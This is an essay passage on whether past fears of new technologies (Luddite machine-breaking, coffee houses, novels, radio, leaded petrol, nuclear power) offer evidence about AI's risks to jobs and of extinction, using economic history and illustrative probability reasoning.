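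Hobsbawm also noticed that workers accepted machines that did not threaten them. Printers made little trouble over power presses. When Lancashire workers attacked spinning machines in 1778–80, they spared those with 24 spindles or fewer and destroyed the larger ones, which were suitable only for factories.

In *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963), the historian E. P. Thompson saw Luddism as the crisis point at which Parliament gave up the old laws protecting workers and imposed a free market "against the will and conscience" of working people. He also took seriously the evidence that some Luddites were planning a revolution. Malcolm Thomis disagreed in a 1970 history, treating Luddism as an industrial dispute with little politics in it. Griffin reports that Matthew Roberts has more recently described the Midlands attacks as one of the last episodes of an older, largely rural kind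 of protest.

Hobsbawm's account fits the Midlands best. It fits Yorkshire less well, because the croppers there broke shearing frames that did their job, and a better piece rate would not have saved the trade. Hobsbawm himself counted the croppers among the workers who did resist new machines, so modern defenders of the Luddites go too far when they say that the Luddites had nothing against machinery. But even the croppers objected to particular machines for reasons they could state, and nothing in their demands suggests technophobia or an inherited dread of human inventions.

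### What happened to the weavers

Whether the fears were mistaken depends partly on wages, and the best evidence concerns handloom weavers, who wove cotton cloth at home. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, first describe how spinning machines helped these weavers. Spinning 100 pounds of cotton into yarn took more than 50,000 hours of work in the early 1700s, but only 300 by about 1795. The cheap yarn increased demand for weavers, so they earned well, and many displaced spinners became weavers. Attacks on spinning machines largely stopped after 1779.

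This experience made economists optimistic. In 1819 David Ricardo, one of the founders of economics, told Parliament that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. By then, however, weavers' average weekly pay had fallen from 240 pence in 1806 to about 100, and by 1830 it was 75. A parliamentary committee calculated how much flour, oatmeal, potatoes or meat a week's earnings would buy, and the average fell from 281 pounds around 1800 to 103 pounds around 1820. In 1821 Ricardo added a chapter to his main book saying he had changed his mind.

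Acemoglu and Johnson blame the power loom for much of this, but their own figures make that doubtful for the early years. In 1820 Britain had about 14,000 power looms and 240,000 handloom weavers, and the number of handloom weavers was still rising. The first power looms were hardly faster than a good handloom. Weaving was also easy to learn, so newcomers kept joining the trade as pay fell. The historian E. H. Hunt, whom they quote, thought mechanisation did its decisive damage to weavers' wages after 1820. By 1833 there were at least 100,000 power looms. If the Lancashire Luddites thought the power loom was the main cause of their poverty in 1812, they were probably wrong, though they were right that it would reduce weavers' wages.

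The croppers lost work sooner. A count from 1817 found about a third of Yorkshire's croppers unemployed and many others working only part-time.

### The quarrel over wages

British workers on average, not only weavers, gained little for decades, according to Robert Allen's *Engels' pause* (2009). Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46%, but real wages (wages adjusted for the cost of living) rose by only 12%. Capital's share of national income rose from about 20% to over 40%. Allen named this period of slow wage growth after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in 1845. Allen thinks new machinery raised the demand for capital and so raised profits, which paid for further investment until wages could catch up.

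In *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, Crafts (2020) disputes the size of the gap. He calculates that Allen's method should give 39% for output per worker, and newer data give about the same. He also thinks Allen used the wrong prices to work out who received the gains. The cost of living is the right measure of what a worker could buy, but labour's share of national income depends on the prices of what the country produced. Those prices rose more slowly, because exports such as cotton cloth were becoming much cheaper. With this correction, labour's share hardly changed, and most of the growth in profits came at the expense of landowners.

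Economists also disagree about wages. The 12% figure is Charles Feinstein's. Gregory Clark has published more optimistic estimates, as have Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf, though neither Allen nor Crafts finds Clark's wage data convincing.

| Estimate | Rise in real wages, 1780–1840 |
|---|---|
| Feinstein | 12% |
| Feinstein's wages with Allen's cost of living | 18% |
| Humphries and Weisdorf | 35% |
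| Clark | 46.5% |

These differences matter a lot for theories of inequality, but less for judging the Luddites. Even Clark's figure is about 0.6% a year, which many people would hardly have noticed, and nobody disputes that the weavers' earnings collapsed.

Crafts also points out that Britain's population was growing much faster than before, and that in earlier centuries growth on that scale would have pushed wages down. He estimates that without industrial progress real wages might have fallen by about a quarter by 1820. If so, slow wage growth was a fairly good result for the average worker, though not for a weaver or a cropper.

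### Right about themselves, wrong about the long run

By Allen's figures, real wages rose by 123% between 1840 and 1900, faster than output per worker, and they rose much further in the twentieth century. If machine breakers had stopped mechanisation everywhere, their descendants would have been far poorer. The Luddites were mistaken if they expected machinery to impoverish working people for ever.

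But most of them were worried about their own trades and families. A weaver who was 25 in 1806 was 49 in 1830, when the average weekly wage in the trade was less than a third of what it had been in 1806. His grandchildren's prosperity does not show that he misjudged his own prospects. A fear can be right about the people who hold it even if it is wrong about the long run, and historians looking back over two centuries will tend to see only the long-run error.

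The later gains did not follow automatically from the machines. Acemoglu and Johnson attribute them partly to new kinds of work in railways, engineering, repair and offices, and partly to trade unions and wider voting rights. Before 1832, fewer than one man in ten could vote, and the law kept workers from bargaining together. This supports the lag concern, since factories spread decades before the institutions that helped workers share in the profits.

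### The lump of labour

Andreessen's 2023 essay goes beyond the claim that workers gain in the end. He writes that every major new technology has led to more jobs at higher wages, and that people who fear otherwise commit the "lump of labour" fallacy. This is the mistake of thinking that an economy contains a fixed amount of work, so that whatever a machine does is lost to people. If a machine makes cloth cheaper, buyers have money left over for other things, and somebody has to make those. Andreessen argues that human wants are endless, so there will always be more work to do.

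The radical journalist William Cobbett made much the same argument in an open letter to the Luddites in 1816, though by 1831 he had turned against threshing machines. The fallacy is real, and the spinners who became weavers show how displaced workers can find new jobs. But the Luddites did not have to commit it, because a cropper could believe that England would have plenty of work in 1850 and still expect that nobody would pay him to crop cloth.

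Andreessen's argument also depends on people keeping an advantage in some kinds of work. Endless wants create endless demand for goods and services, but demand for human labour only if people can supply some of them better or more cheaply than machines. People kept such an advantage over every earlier machine. A power loom, for example, could not repair itself, keep accounts or teach children.

Economists reply that people could still have work even if AI were better at everything, because of what they call comparative advantage. Suppose that in an hour an AI system can draft 100 contracts or answer 20 customer calls, while a person can draft one contract or answer two calls. Answering a call takes the system as long as drafting five contracts, but takes the person only as long as drafting half of one. As long as there are not enough AI systems to do all the work, more gets done if they draft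 contracts and leave some calls to people.

But comparative advantage does not guarantee a decent wage. If an hour of the system's time costs 50 cents, each call costs 2.5 cents, and an employer has no reason to pay a person who answers two calls an hour more than 5 cents an hour. Wages would be higher if computing power stayed scarce and expensive, or if customers were willing to pay extra to talk to a person. Ricardo described the extreme case in an 1821 letter, writing that if machines could do everything workers did, there would be "no demand for labor". Andreessen expects such a world to be very rich. He may be right, but people without wages would need some other way to get a share of its wealth.

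### AI and jobs in late 2026

AI had not caused mass unemployment by the end of 2026. HRD America reported that the American unemployment rate was 4.0% in November, although hiring had stalled. According to Fortune, Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies had attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is a small number, since American employers usually lay off more than a million people a month.

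There are clearer signs of trouble in hiring. In a November report covered by Axios, the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US found that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than if its pre-pandemic trend had continued, mainly because employers had not hired people. They suggest AI as a possible cause. Higher interest rates and excessive hiring just after the pandemic could also explain part of the gap, and nobody has yet convincingly separated these causes.

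A low national unemployment rate is only limited reassurance, because it doesn't reflect falling pay among people who still have work. Acemoglu and Johnson note that Britain had no mass unemployment in the early nineteenth century, but that hundreds of thousands of handloom weavers stayed in their trade while their pay collapsed.

### From jobs to extinction

In CSIS's *A Real Risk for Artificial Intelligence*, James Lewis cites the English workers who attacked machines to show that fear of mass unemployment is old and mistaken. He quickly moves on to fear of an AI takeover, which he treats as a product of similar anxieties, and compares worries about AI with the belief in witchcraft. His case on jobs is reasonable, and he concedes that societies can fail to share the gains from automation, which is much of what went wrong for the weavers.

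The Luddite case is of little use for judging existential risk. The croppers hated shearing frames because the machines did what their owners wanted, and they did not fear that the owners would lose control of them. What happened to the croppers is therefore no evidence about loss of control. The story is also reassuring only because wages recovered for later generations, and an extinction would leave no later generations to recover.

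## Coffee, novels and radio: what a list of unfounded panics can prove

The Luddites suffered much of what they feared, so they are a poor example for anyone who wants to dismiss concern about AI. Coffee houses, novels and radio are much better examples, because few people now think any of them did great harm, and some of the old warnings are funny. These alarms all date from after 1500, so they can't show how premodern people felt about inventions. But they may support the simpler claim that people often panic about new things and are usually wrong.

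### A collection of old alarms

Pessimists Archive, the project that Andreessen cites, collects newspaper clippings about inventions from when they were new. The writer Louis Anslow runs it, on the theory that the best cure for fear of new things is to look back at fear of old ones. His subjects, according to Freethink's *Louis Anslow*, include a campaign against manufactured ice, a 1912 American attempt to ban faked photographs, and a surgeon general's warning that Pac-Man could make children violent. The project's newsletter has also covered the Sony Walkman and a century of predictions that robots were about to take all the jobs.

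Supporters of Anslow's project, Pessimists Archive, openly back it "in the name of encouraging and defending technological progress". One of the endorsements on the site is from the computer scientist Andrew Ng, who wonders whether statements about AI and human extinction will appear there once the current alarm dies down.

The clippings are real, and they show that people have used the same phrases about one invention after another. Pessimists Archive's *Plane Stupid (1928)* describes a New York Times article from that year that already compared doubts about aeroplanes with earlier doubts about cars and bicycles. But a clipping is better evidence that somebody was worried than that many people were, because newspapers tend to print odd opinions.

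Some of the worries were also reasonable. The 1928 article includes an earlier warning that the driver of a horseless carriage must pay more attention, because there is no longer an intelligent horse to help with the steering. Road crashes now kill more than a million people a year. The warning was not foolish, even though most people still think cars are worth having.

### Charles II and the coffee houses

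The first English coffee house opened in Oxford in 1650, and London's first opened two years later. Customers went for news as much as for coffee, which worried Charles II, whose father had been beheaded in 1649. *The Rise of the Coffeehouse Reconsidered* (Cowan, 2004) describes how the king repeatedly considered closing them. In 1666 his chief minister, the Earl of Clarendon, proposed banning coffee houses and using spies to record what customers said. Another minister, William Coventry, objected that the tax on coffee was valuable, that a ban would cause resentment, and that the king's friends spoke more freely in coffee houses than anywhere else.

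Charles finally issued a ban on 29 December 1675. In *A Proclamation for the Suppression of Coffee-Houses* he complained that coffee-houses attracted "Idle and disaffected persons", that tradesmen wasted time in them, and that customers spread "False, Malitious and Scandalous Reports" about his government. From 10 January nobody was to sell coffee, chocolate, sherbet or tea for drinking on the premises. Charles did not claim that coffee was bad for anyone. One of his judges suggested letting people buy coffee to take away, since the nuisance was forty or fifty people sitting in a room together.

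The coffee sellers petitioned him, saying the ban would ruin them. His legal advisers could not agree whether he had the power to cancel licences that magistrates had granted under an act of Parliament. Two days before the ban was due to begin, he postponed it for six months, and then let it lapse.

This was hardly a moral panic, because it was mainly the king and his allies who were alarmed. One Londoner, Ralph Verney, predicted that people would go on meeting even if they had nothing but tobacco. But the king's alarm had some basis. In October 1676 the government abandoned a naval expedition against the pirates of Algiers because news of it had reached the coffee houses, where it feared the pirates had spies. A month later the secretary of state learned that two clerks in his own office had been selling or passing foreign news to the people who wrote the coffee houses' newsletters.

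Scott Alexander points out on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that coffee-house organising later contributed to the revolution of 1688, which removed Charles's brother James II, and to the French Revolution. The evidence hardly supports a stronger claim. James fell after a Dutch invasion, and Cowan stresses that most coffee houses fitted comfortably into London life and even hosted parish meetings. Still, Charles was partly right to fear that free political talk would weaken the monarchy. Most people today are glad of the result, but they judge it by different values from his.

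### Novels and the ruin of the young

The alarm about novels is a better example of a moral panic. It was strongest in Britain between about 1770 and 1830, when commercial libraries rented out fiction by the volume. Kelly (1985), in *'This Pestiferous Reading'*, quotes a 1792 book that described girls bent over novels from morning to night, to the ruin of "both body and soul", and partly blamed novels for an increase in prostitution. A letter to the *Gentleman's Magazine* in 1797 warned that a young woman who read novels would never enjoy any other kind of book. In 1821 a Liverpool magazine printed what it called the true story of a young businessman bankrupted by his addiction to novels. Two weeks later, another contributor compared novels to strong drink.

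In 1797 a magazine reader accused critics of novels of "novellophobia", which suggests that people were already making fun of such fears during the panic. Vogorinčić (2008), in *The Novel-Reading Panic in 18th-Century in England*, concludes that the reaction had all the main elements of a moral panic as sociologists define it.

Kelly thinks much of the hostility to novels came from worries about class. Middle-class and professional critics associated novels with the aristocracy, and feared that tradesmen's daughters and servants would pick up the loose morals of the rich. They presented this social worry as a moral one. The hostility faded after Walter Scott's respectable and enormously popular novels showed critics that fiction could improve its readers.

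Nobody has produced good evidence that novels increased prostitution, so the critics who feared this seem to have been wrong. Their fear that novels could lead readers to suicide is harder to dismiss. History Today's *The Media's First Moral Panic* describes how people blamed a series of suicides on Goethe's *The Sorrows of Young Werther* (1774), whose hero shoots himself. Few of those cases are well documented. But in 1974 the sociologist David Phillips found that suicides in the United States rose after newspapers put a suicide on the front page, and he named this the Werther effect. Later research has mostly supported him, and health authorities now ask journalists not to describe methods. The evidence is weaker for fiction than for news, but the people who worried about *Werther* were right that reading about a suicide can lead to imitation.

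### Railway stories that are too good to check

Railway travel provides the most entertaining anecdotes, several of which are probably false. According to one, a Bavarian medical board warned in the 1830s that the speed of trains would give passengers a brain disease, *delirium furiosum*, and that even watching a train might do so. Joerges (1994) notes in *Expertise Lost* that collections of historical sources and books on medical history have reprinted the report. The website When the World Shook says that no board of that name existed in Bavaria in 1835 and that researchers have searched the state archives without finding the document. The site is anonymous, so its claims alone do not settle the matter, but it also sensibly points out that doctors knew people had galloped on horses at similar speeds for centuries.

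In another story, Dionysius Lardner, a professor in London, declared that passengers on fast trains would suffocate. The car blog Hooniverse's *Thursday Trivia* reports that there is no record of him holding this opinion. In a third, Victorians believed that a woman's uterus would fly out of her body at 50 miles an hour. IFLScience's *People Once Believed That Women's Uteruses Would Fly Out On Speeding Trains* credits this story to the anthropologist Genevieve Bell, who told it in a Wall Street Journal interview. A modern interview is not evidence of what Victorians thought, though the IFLScience article also quotes an older text that did predict suffocation in long tunnels.

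Early passengers had good reasons to be nervous. According to History Skills' *Trains, terror, and technological change*, a train fire near Versailles killed more than 50 people in 1842, many of whom burned to death because they were locked in their carriages. Lardner's own book on railways warned passengers not to jump out to fetch a hat that had blown off. ianVisits' *How steam trains drove Victorians to acts of madness* explains that railway companies locked the doors to stop passengers from jumping out like this.

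Doctors also saw patients who had no visible injury after a collision but stayed ill for years, a condition known as railway spine. Some thought the shock had damaged the spinal cord. According to Hektoen International, the American neurologist Francis Dercum examined the brains and spinal cords of two such patients after their deaths and found no damage. Those doctors had been wrong about the cause, but their patients really were suffering, and today a doctor might consider post-traumatic stress.

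Trains later became very safe, partly because people had worried about them. In 1889, after a runaway train killed about 80 people near Armagh in Ireland, Parliament made better brakes and signalling compulsory on passenger lines. A false alarm is a warning about a harm that would not have happened even if everyone had ignored the warning, so the fear of railway accidents was not a false alarm. A list of old fears that were followed by good outcomes will mix cases like this with false alarms unless somebody checks the reason for each outcome.

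### Children and the radio

In 1941 the American paediatrician Mary Preston published a study of several hundred children aged 6 to 16. She concluded that more than half were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and at the cinema, and that many consumed them "much as a chronic alcoholic does drink". The heaviest listeners were more nervous and slept and ate worse. Orben (2020), in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, discusses the study alongside the growth of radio in the United States, from 1.5 million sets in 1923 to 44 million in 1940. In 1935 the child-study expert Sidonie Gruenberg called radio an intruder that no lock would keep out, but she also observed that films, cars, telephones and cheap paperbacks had each frightened parents in the same way.

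Amy Orben, now a psychologist at Cambridge, came across Preston's article while finishing a doctorate on social media and teenagers' mental health. She told Feifer, who hosted a podcast also called Pessimists Archive, that it was exactly the conversation she had been having for three years. In 2019 she and Andrew Przybylski published an analysis of more than 350,000 adolescents. Digital technology use accounted for less than half a percent of the differences in their well-being, and eating potatoes had an association of nearly the same size.

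That result is an average across hundreds of thousands of people. A very small average effect could mean that hardly anybody is affected, or that a few are badly harmed while others benefit. It is also a correlation. Unhappy teenagers may spend more time online because they are unhappy, just as Preston's nervous children may have turned to the radio because they were nervous.

### Orben's cycle, stage by stage

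Orben argues that such episodes follow a four-stage cycle. She named it after Sisyphus, whom the Greek gods condemned forever to push a boulder back up a hill each time it rolled down.

The cycle begins when a new technology becomes popular, especially among children, and adults connect it with some trouble that already worries them. In the 1950s, Americans were anxious about juvenile delinquency and suspected comic books of causing it. Orben thinks people make this connection easily because they tend to believe that technology changes society and that society has little power over technology.

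Then politicians get involved, because standing up to the makers of comics is popular and much easier than dealing with poverty or bad schools. Senator Estes Kefauver made his name partly through hearings on comics, where the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham testified that reading them contributed to delinquency. Politicians have increasingly passed the question on to scientists by funding research and promising to act on it.

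In the third stage, the scientists start over by asking whether the technology as a whole harms children as a whole, which is too broad a question to have a useful answer. After some years they move on to particular children and particular content, and then to whether children's problems affect how they use the technology. Researchers repeated these steps for film, radio and television because they had no shared theory that would let them apply what they had learned to the next invention.

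Finally, the research arrives too late to guide policy, a newer technology appears, and the public starts worrying about that instead. Orben observes that evidence did not calm the public in any of her cases, which is awkward for anyone compiling a list of unfounded fears. People stopped worrying about radio because they had television to worry about, not because researchers had shown that radio was harmless. Radio probably was harmless, or nearly so, but the end of the alarm doesn't show that it was.

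Her term "technology panic" also means something weaker than "moral panic". She defines it as a time of intense, widespread worry about a technology, whether or not the worry is out of proportion. She objects to wasted research, and expects that somebody will eventually invent a technology that does serious harm. She warns that by the time its effects are clear, it may be so much a part of daily life that controlling it is slow and expensive. She takes this problem from David Collingridge's 1980 book on the control of technology.

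Orben develops the warning in later work with Nathan Matias of Cornell University. *Fixing the science of digital technology harms* (Orben and Matias, 2025) opens with the death of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London who took her own life in 2017. A coroner gave the cause as "depression and the negative effects of online content", while scientists were still debating whether such content does harm at all. According to an article from the University of Cambridge, Orben and Matias now see a cycle in which companies release products to millions of people before finishing basic safety tests, and leave the study of harm to university researchers who have little money and cannot get the data. Good evidence therefore comes late, and governments hesitate to regulate without it, which gives companies even less reason to pay for safety research.

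Orben and Matias propose public registers where people can report harm, as they already do with polluted rivers. They would also require less evidence before starting to test a remedy, and less still if a company obstructs research. Their concern is that science lags behind technology, including AI.

Under their proposals, a low standard of evidence will sometimes lead to restrictions on harmless things, as happened with comics. The evidence on social media is also still unclear. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2025), which Orben co-wrote, reports that observational studies often find worrying associations while controlled experiments find small, conflicting or no effects. But experiments can miss effects that depend on what a whole group does. If one girl gives up an app that all her friends still use, she may feel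 left out, and her experience will not show what would happen if the whole class gave it up.

Orben gives the best account of why the same fears return, but she doesn't conclude that people should ignore the next one. Nearly all her cases concern children and leisure. They are a good guide to the debate over chatbots and teenagers, but none of them involved a fear of human extinction.

### Alexander on the coffee argument

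In 2024 Alexander wrote about a popular Twitter thread that argued that because people had once feared coffee and it turned out to be safe, AI would be safe too. He found the reasoning so bad that he wondered whether he had misunderstood it. He compares it to arguing that AI is a fish because somebody once wrongly thought that halibut were not fish. The coffee example shows only that fears can be mistaken, which everybody already knew.

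Alexander then considers what better argument people might have in mind. They may mean that most technologies turn out well, but some of their examples, such as overpopulation and global cooling, are not technologies. Or they may mean that the world never ends, but nobody predicted that coffee would end it. The most promising version is that the coffee story is meant to remind listeners of many similar stories, and so of a general rule that alarm is usually misplaced. Alexander replies that one could as easily list dangers people worried about too little, such as tobacco. To use the rule, someone would have to show that false alarms are more common than neglected dangers, and he doubts that anyone has done so.

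Anslow set out to collect "technophobia and moral panics", in the words of Pessimists Archive, so the length of his list can't show what proportion of warnings were wrong. Someone who looks for false alarms will find them however rare they are. If coffee had been picked at random from past alarms, it would be a little evidence that alarms tend to be false. The list is also likely to favour inventions that people still use. From the 1920s, many shoe shops had X-ray machines that showed customers the bones of their feet. Doctors warned about the radiation, and the machines disappeared. Readers who have never heard of them won't think of them as a case where the worriers were right.

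Alexander admits that his own side argues the same way. The AI researcher Stuart Russell likes to recall that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how a chain reaction could produce it. Alexander had liked this story as a warning against being too sure that superintelligent AI is impossible. But it shows only that one expert was wrong about one thing, and experts have also said, correctly, that perpetual motion is impossible. He concludes that such stories can refute someone who is 100% certain, but that few people are that certain.

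### What a panic tells us about the danger

An example with invented numbers makes the point about false alarms more exact. Suppose that out of 1,000 new technologies, 100 are gravely dangerous and 900 are safe. Before learning anything else about one of them, we should put its chance of being dangerous at 10%.

Now suppose that the public panics about 90% of the dangerous technologies and 80% of the safe ones. That makes 90 panics over dangerous technologies and 720 over safe ones. Almost nine in ten panics are false alarms, enough to make a long list. Yet a technology that has caused a panic is slightly more likely to be dangerous than one picked at random. The chance is 90 out of 810, or about 11%, compared with 10%.

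The result changes if the public is bad at noticing real danger. If people panic about only 50% of the dangerous technologies and still panic about 80% of the safe ones, there are 50 panics over dangerous technologies and 720 over safe ones. The chance that a technology people panic about is dangerous then falls to about 6.5%.

| Panic over dangerous technologies | Panic over safe technologies | Chance of danger after a panic | Chance of danger without a panic |
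|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 11.1% | 5.3% |
| 80% | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| 50% | 80% | 6.5% | 21.7% |

The odds of danger after a panic equal the odds before it multiplied by the ratio of the first column to the second. In the first row, the odds start at 1 to 9, and multiplying by 90/80 gives 1.125 to 9, or a probability of 11.1%. Panic is a reason for reassurance only if people panic more often about safe technologies than about dangerous ones. Showing that panic is common does not establish this, because it may be equally common about both.

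Andreessen's first premise therefore supports his argument less than he thinks. If every important technology has set off a panic, as he writes, then panic is equally common over safe and dangerous ones, and the panic about AI is no evidence of whether AI is safe. His argument then rests only on the 10%, or whatever the true figure is.

Anyone who takes panic about a technology as evidence that it is safe must also take the absence of panic as evidence that it is dangerous. In the bottom row of the last column, a technology that nobody panics about has more than a one in five chance of being gravely dangerous. People who dismiss fears of AI rarely say that they would worry more if the public were relaxed about it.

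The bottom row could still be right. People notice what their children are doing, but most never saw inside a chemical works, so comics may well have caused more alarm than some industrial poisons. But nuclear weapons are both dangerous and widely feared. Nobody has counted enough cases to establish the ratio, and it may differ between kinds of technology.

All of this also assumes that we know nothing about the technology except whether people panicked about it. For AI, we can examine arguments and experiments as well.

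### Which cases to count

The example assumed a base rate of 10%, but to get a base rate in real life, somebody has to choose which cases to count. Insurers have the same difficulty with a 60-year-old man who smokes and runs marathons, because smokers die early on average and marathon runners do not. They can at least look for records of marathon runners who smoke, whereas there are no records of earlier machines that could outthink people.

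The base rate of catastrophe is close to zero if AI belongs with coffee, novels and radio, but much higher if it belongs with weapons. Some people who worry about AI compare it with the arrival of a more capable species or a better-armed civilisation, which has often gone very badly for those already there. Each comparison is partly right, because a chatbot is a consumer product, AI can help to make weapons, and a system that plans better than people would resemble a rival in some ways. Choosing one class and ignoring the others therefore decides most of the argument in advance.

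Claims about pessimists' forecasting record have the same problem. In *Everything is (going to be) awesome*, a reply to two widely read predictions of AI-driven economic collapse, Westenberg writes that pessimists have "the best narratives and the worst track record". This may be true of people who predict economic collapse. Showing that it is also true of people who warn about new technologies, or of people who warn about extinction, would require a separate count for each group.

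No surviving society can have its own extinction on record, so the many failed predictions of the end of the world do not make warnings of extinction especially easy to judge. If 100 civilisations each built the same kind of machine and it destroyed 90 of them, historians in the other ten would find that every prediction of their own civilisation's extinction had been false. They would find the same if the machine had been harmless. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called this selection effect an "anthropic shadow" in 2010.

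Philosophers disagree about how much our survival can tell us about past dangers. John Leslie imagined a prisoner who survives a firing squad because all fifty marksmen miss. The prisoner would not be alive to notice any other outcome, but he would still be right to suspect that they missed on purpose. By the same reasoning, our survival is some evidence that past dangers were not enormous. That seems right about dangers people have lived with for a very long time, such as asteroids. Our survival is much weaker evidence about a technology that nobody has built, because we have not yet been exposed to its dangers.

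### Starting from a low number

People who dismiss AI risk can best reply by giving up the claim that panic is reassuring and relying on the base rate alone. Very few inventions have caused a catastrophe on the scale of a world war, and none has caused human extinction. Anyone who predicts that the next one will should therefore start from a low probability and provide strong evidence specific to the case. This is a fair demand even of people with clever arguments, since many clever arguments about the future have been wrong.

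The lower the starting probability, the stronger the evidence must be. Suppose, again for illustration, that someone gives AI a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction, then finds evidence that is 20 times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. That is good evidence by most standards, but it raises the probability only to about 2%. Someone who started at 10% would end at about 69%. Two reasonable people could agree about every experiment and still disagree this much because they began by comparing AI with different things.

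With extinction at stake, even 2% would be too high to ignore. A sceptic who wants a lower figure can argue that the evidence is weaker than it looks, or that the starting figure of 1 in 1,000 was too high. To make either argument, the sceptic has to discuss AI itself, and the history of coffee will not help much with that.

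## Leaded petrol and nuclear power: warnings ignored and fears that did harm

A list of harmless inventions leaves out the warnings that people should have heeded. Governments can ignore a danger that turns out to be real, as the United States did with leaded petrol, or act out of fear in a way that kills more people than it saves, as some governments probably did with nuclear power.

### The argument over leaded petrol

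In the early 1920s Thomas Midgley and his colleagues at General Motors found that adding a small amount of tetraethyl lead, a liquid lead compound, to petrol stopped engines from knocking, which happens when fuel explodes at the wrong moment. Preventing knock made more powerful engines possible. Leaded petrol went on sale in February 1923.

Doctors already knew that lead poisoned painters and printers. Rosner and Markowitz's *A 'Gift of God'?* describes how, in October 1922, before leaded petrol went on sale, the chemist William Mansfield Clark warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably hang in the air over busy roads. One official suggested an investigation, but the head of the division that would have carried it out objected that it might take a year and proposed relying on the manufacturers for data. The Surgeon General, who ran the service, then asked the manufacturers.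 Midgley replied that they had no experimental data, but that the average street would probably be free of lead.

General Motors paid the federal Bureau of Mines to study the exhaust fumes and asked it not to issue progress reports, because newspapers might print "scare headlines". Ethyl, the company that sold the additive, later obtained the right to approve the results before publication. Bureau officials avoided the word "lead" in letters to each other.

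In late October 1924, five of the 49 workers at Standard Oil's tetraethyl lead plant in New Jersey died, and 35 others suffered tremors, hallucinations and other symptoms of severe poisoning. A supervisor told reporters that the men "probably went insane because they worked too hard". Workers at a DuPont plant called their building the House of the Butterflies because so many snatched at insects that were not there. *The Ethyl conflict & the media* puts total deaths at 17 or more. New York City, Philadelphia and other places banned leaded petrol. The day after the fifth New Jersey worker died, the Bureau of Mines announced that exhaust from the fuel posed no danger to the public.

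The Surgeon General held a conference in Washington on 20 May 1925. Frank Howard, speaking for Ethyl, called the additive an "apparent gift of God" that would save petroleum, and asked whether the country should give it up because some animals had died in experiments. Midgley blamed the deaths on careless workers. He had once washed his hands in tetraethyl lead in front of reporters to show it was safe, although he had taken a long holiday the year before to recover from lead poisoning.

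Alice Hamilton, one of the country's leading experts on lead, was more worried about the public than about the factories. A factory owner could control conditions inside a building, she said, but "how are you going to control the whole country?" Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that lead poisoning would "come on so insidiously" that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government noticed. He thought the makers should have to prove leaded petrol harmless before selling it.

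Howard's speech made such critics look like enemies of progress. Environmental Health News reports that when a newspaper asked Henderson and Midgley whether leaded petrol would poison people, Midgley joked about the public's concerns. But most of the health officials at the conference thought it unfair to ban a useful product without proof of harm, and they were neither hostile nor corrupt.

Emery Hayhurst, of the Ohio health department, argued that 27 months of leaded petrol sales should have been long enough to reveal any poisonings. This was a poor test for a poison that builds up slowly. Few people knew that Hayhurst was also a consultant to Ethyl. In private, he largely agreed with a colleague that the public should stop using lead, but he feared that "human progress cannot go on under such restrictions".

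Ethyl suspended sales that May, and the Surgeon General appointed seven experts to investigate. The conference had asked for an answer by 1 January if possible, according to the committee's report (Howell, Chesley and colleagues, 1926). In the few months available, the committee examined 252 men, mostly drivers and garage workers, and compared those who used leaded petrol with those who did not. It found "at present no good grounds" for a ban.

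The committee did notice that some of the men had stored small amounts of lead in their bodies. It warned that longer use might cause chronic disease and urged Congress to fund further research, but Congress never did. Robert Kehoe, Ethyl's scientific consultant, took over the research with industry money and reported no evidence of a hazard to the public.

### How long it took to stop

American regulators began to reduce lead in petrol in the 1970s, partly because it ruined catalytic converters, which clean exhaust gases. They banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in July 2021, almost a century after Clark's letter. Some small aircraft still burn leaded fuel.

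The average amount of lead in Americans' blood fell by 78% between the late 1970s and about 1990, as oil companies took lead out of petrol. Manufacturers had also stopped sealing most food cans with lead solder, so petrol does not explain the whole fall. In 2022 Michael McFarland, Matt Hauer and Aaron Reuben combined blood surveys with records of petrol use and estimated that childhood lead exposure had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by an average of 2.6 points. That is too little to notice in one person, but it adds up to more than 800 million points across the population.

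Lead also raises blood pressure and contributes to heart disease. The United Nations Environment Programme credits the end of leaded petrol with preventing more than 1.2 million early deaths a year. This figure is much less certain than the fall in blood lead, because a doctor cannot tell whether lead caused a particular heart attack.

Heeding Henderson would have had drawbacks, but it would not have threatened the future of the car. General Motors' own researchers knew that alcohol also reduced knock. Drivers might have paid more for fuel or put up with weaker engines for a time.

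### Reactors and the fuels that replaced them

The accidents at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in 1986 and Fukushima in Japan in 2011 did most to turn people against nuclear power. Chernobyl and Fukushima released large amounts of radioactive material, so the danger was real. But other sources of electricity also kill people. Most of coal's victims die of heart and lung disease caused by air pollution, and no one commemorates them as a group. Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* reports that nuclear power appears safer than coal for each unit of energy, even after counting the cancer deaths that scientists expect from the accidents.

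Germany got about a quarter of its electricity from nuclear power before Fukushima. In the weeks after the accident, an estimated 250,000 people protested, and Angela Merkel's government took eight of the country's seventeen reactors off the grid. It then decided to close the rest by 2022, though the last three ran until April 2023.

Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, estimated the cost of Germany's reactor closures. They trained a model on hourly records to predict each power station's output from demand, fuel prices, the weather and other factors, then ran it as if the closed reactors had stayed open. By comparing the results with and without the closures, they found that most of the lost electricity had been replaced by coal power and imports. They calculated how much dirtier the air had become near the coal plants, how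 many people this would kill, and the monetary value of those deaths and the other costs.

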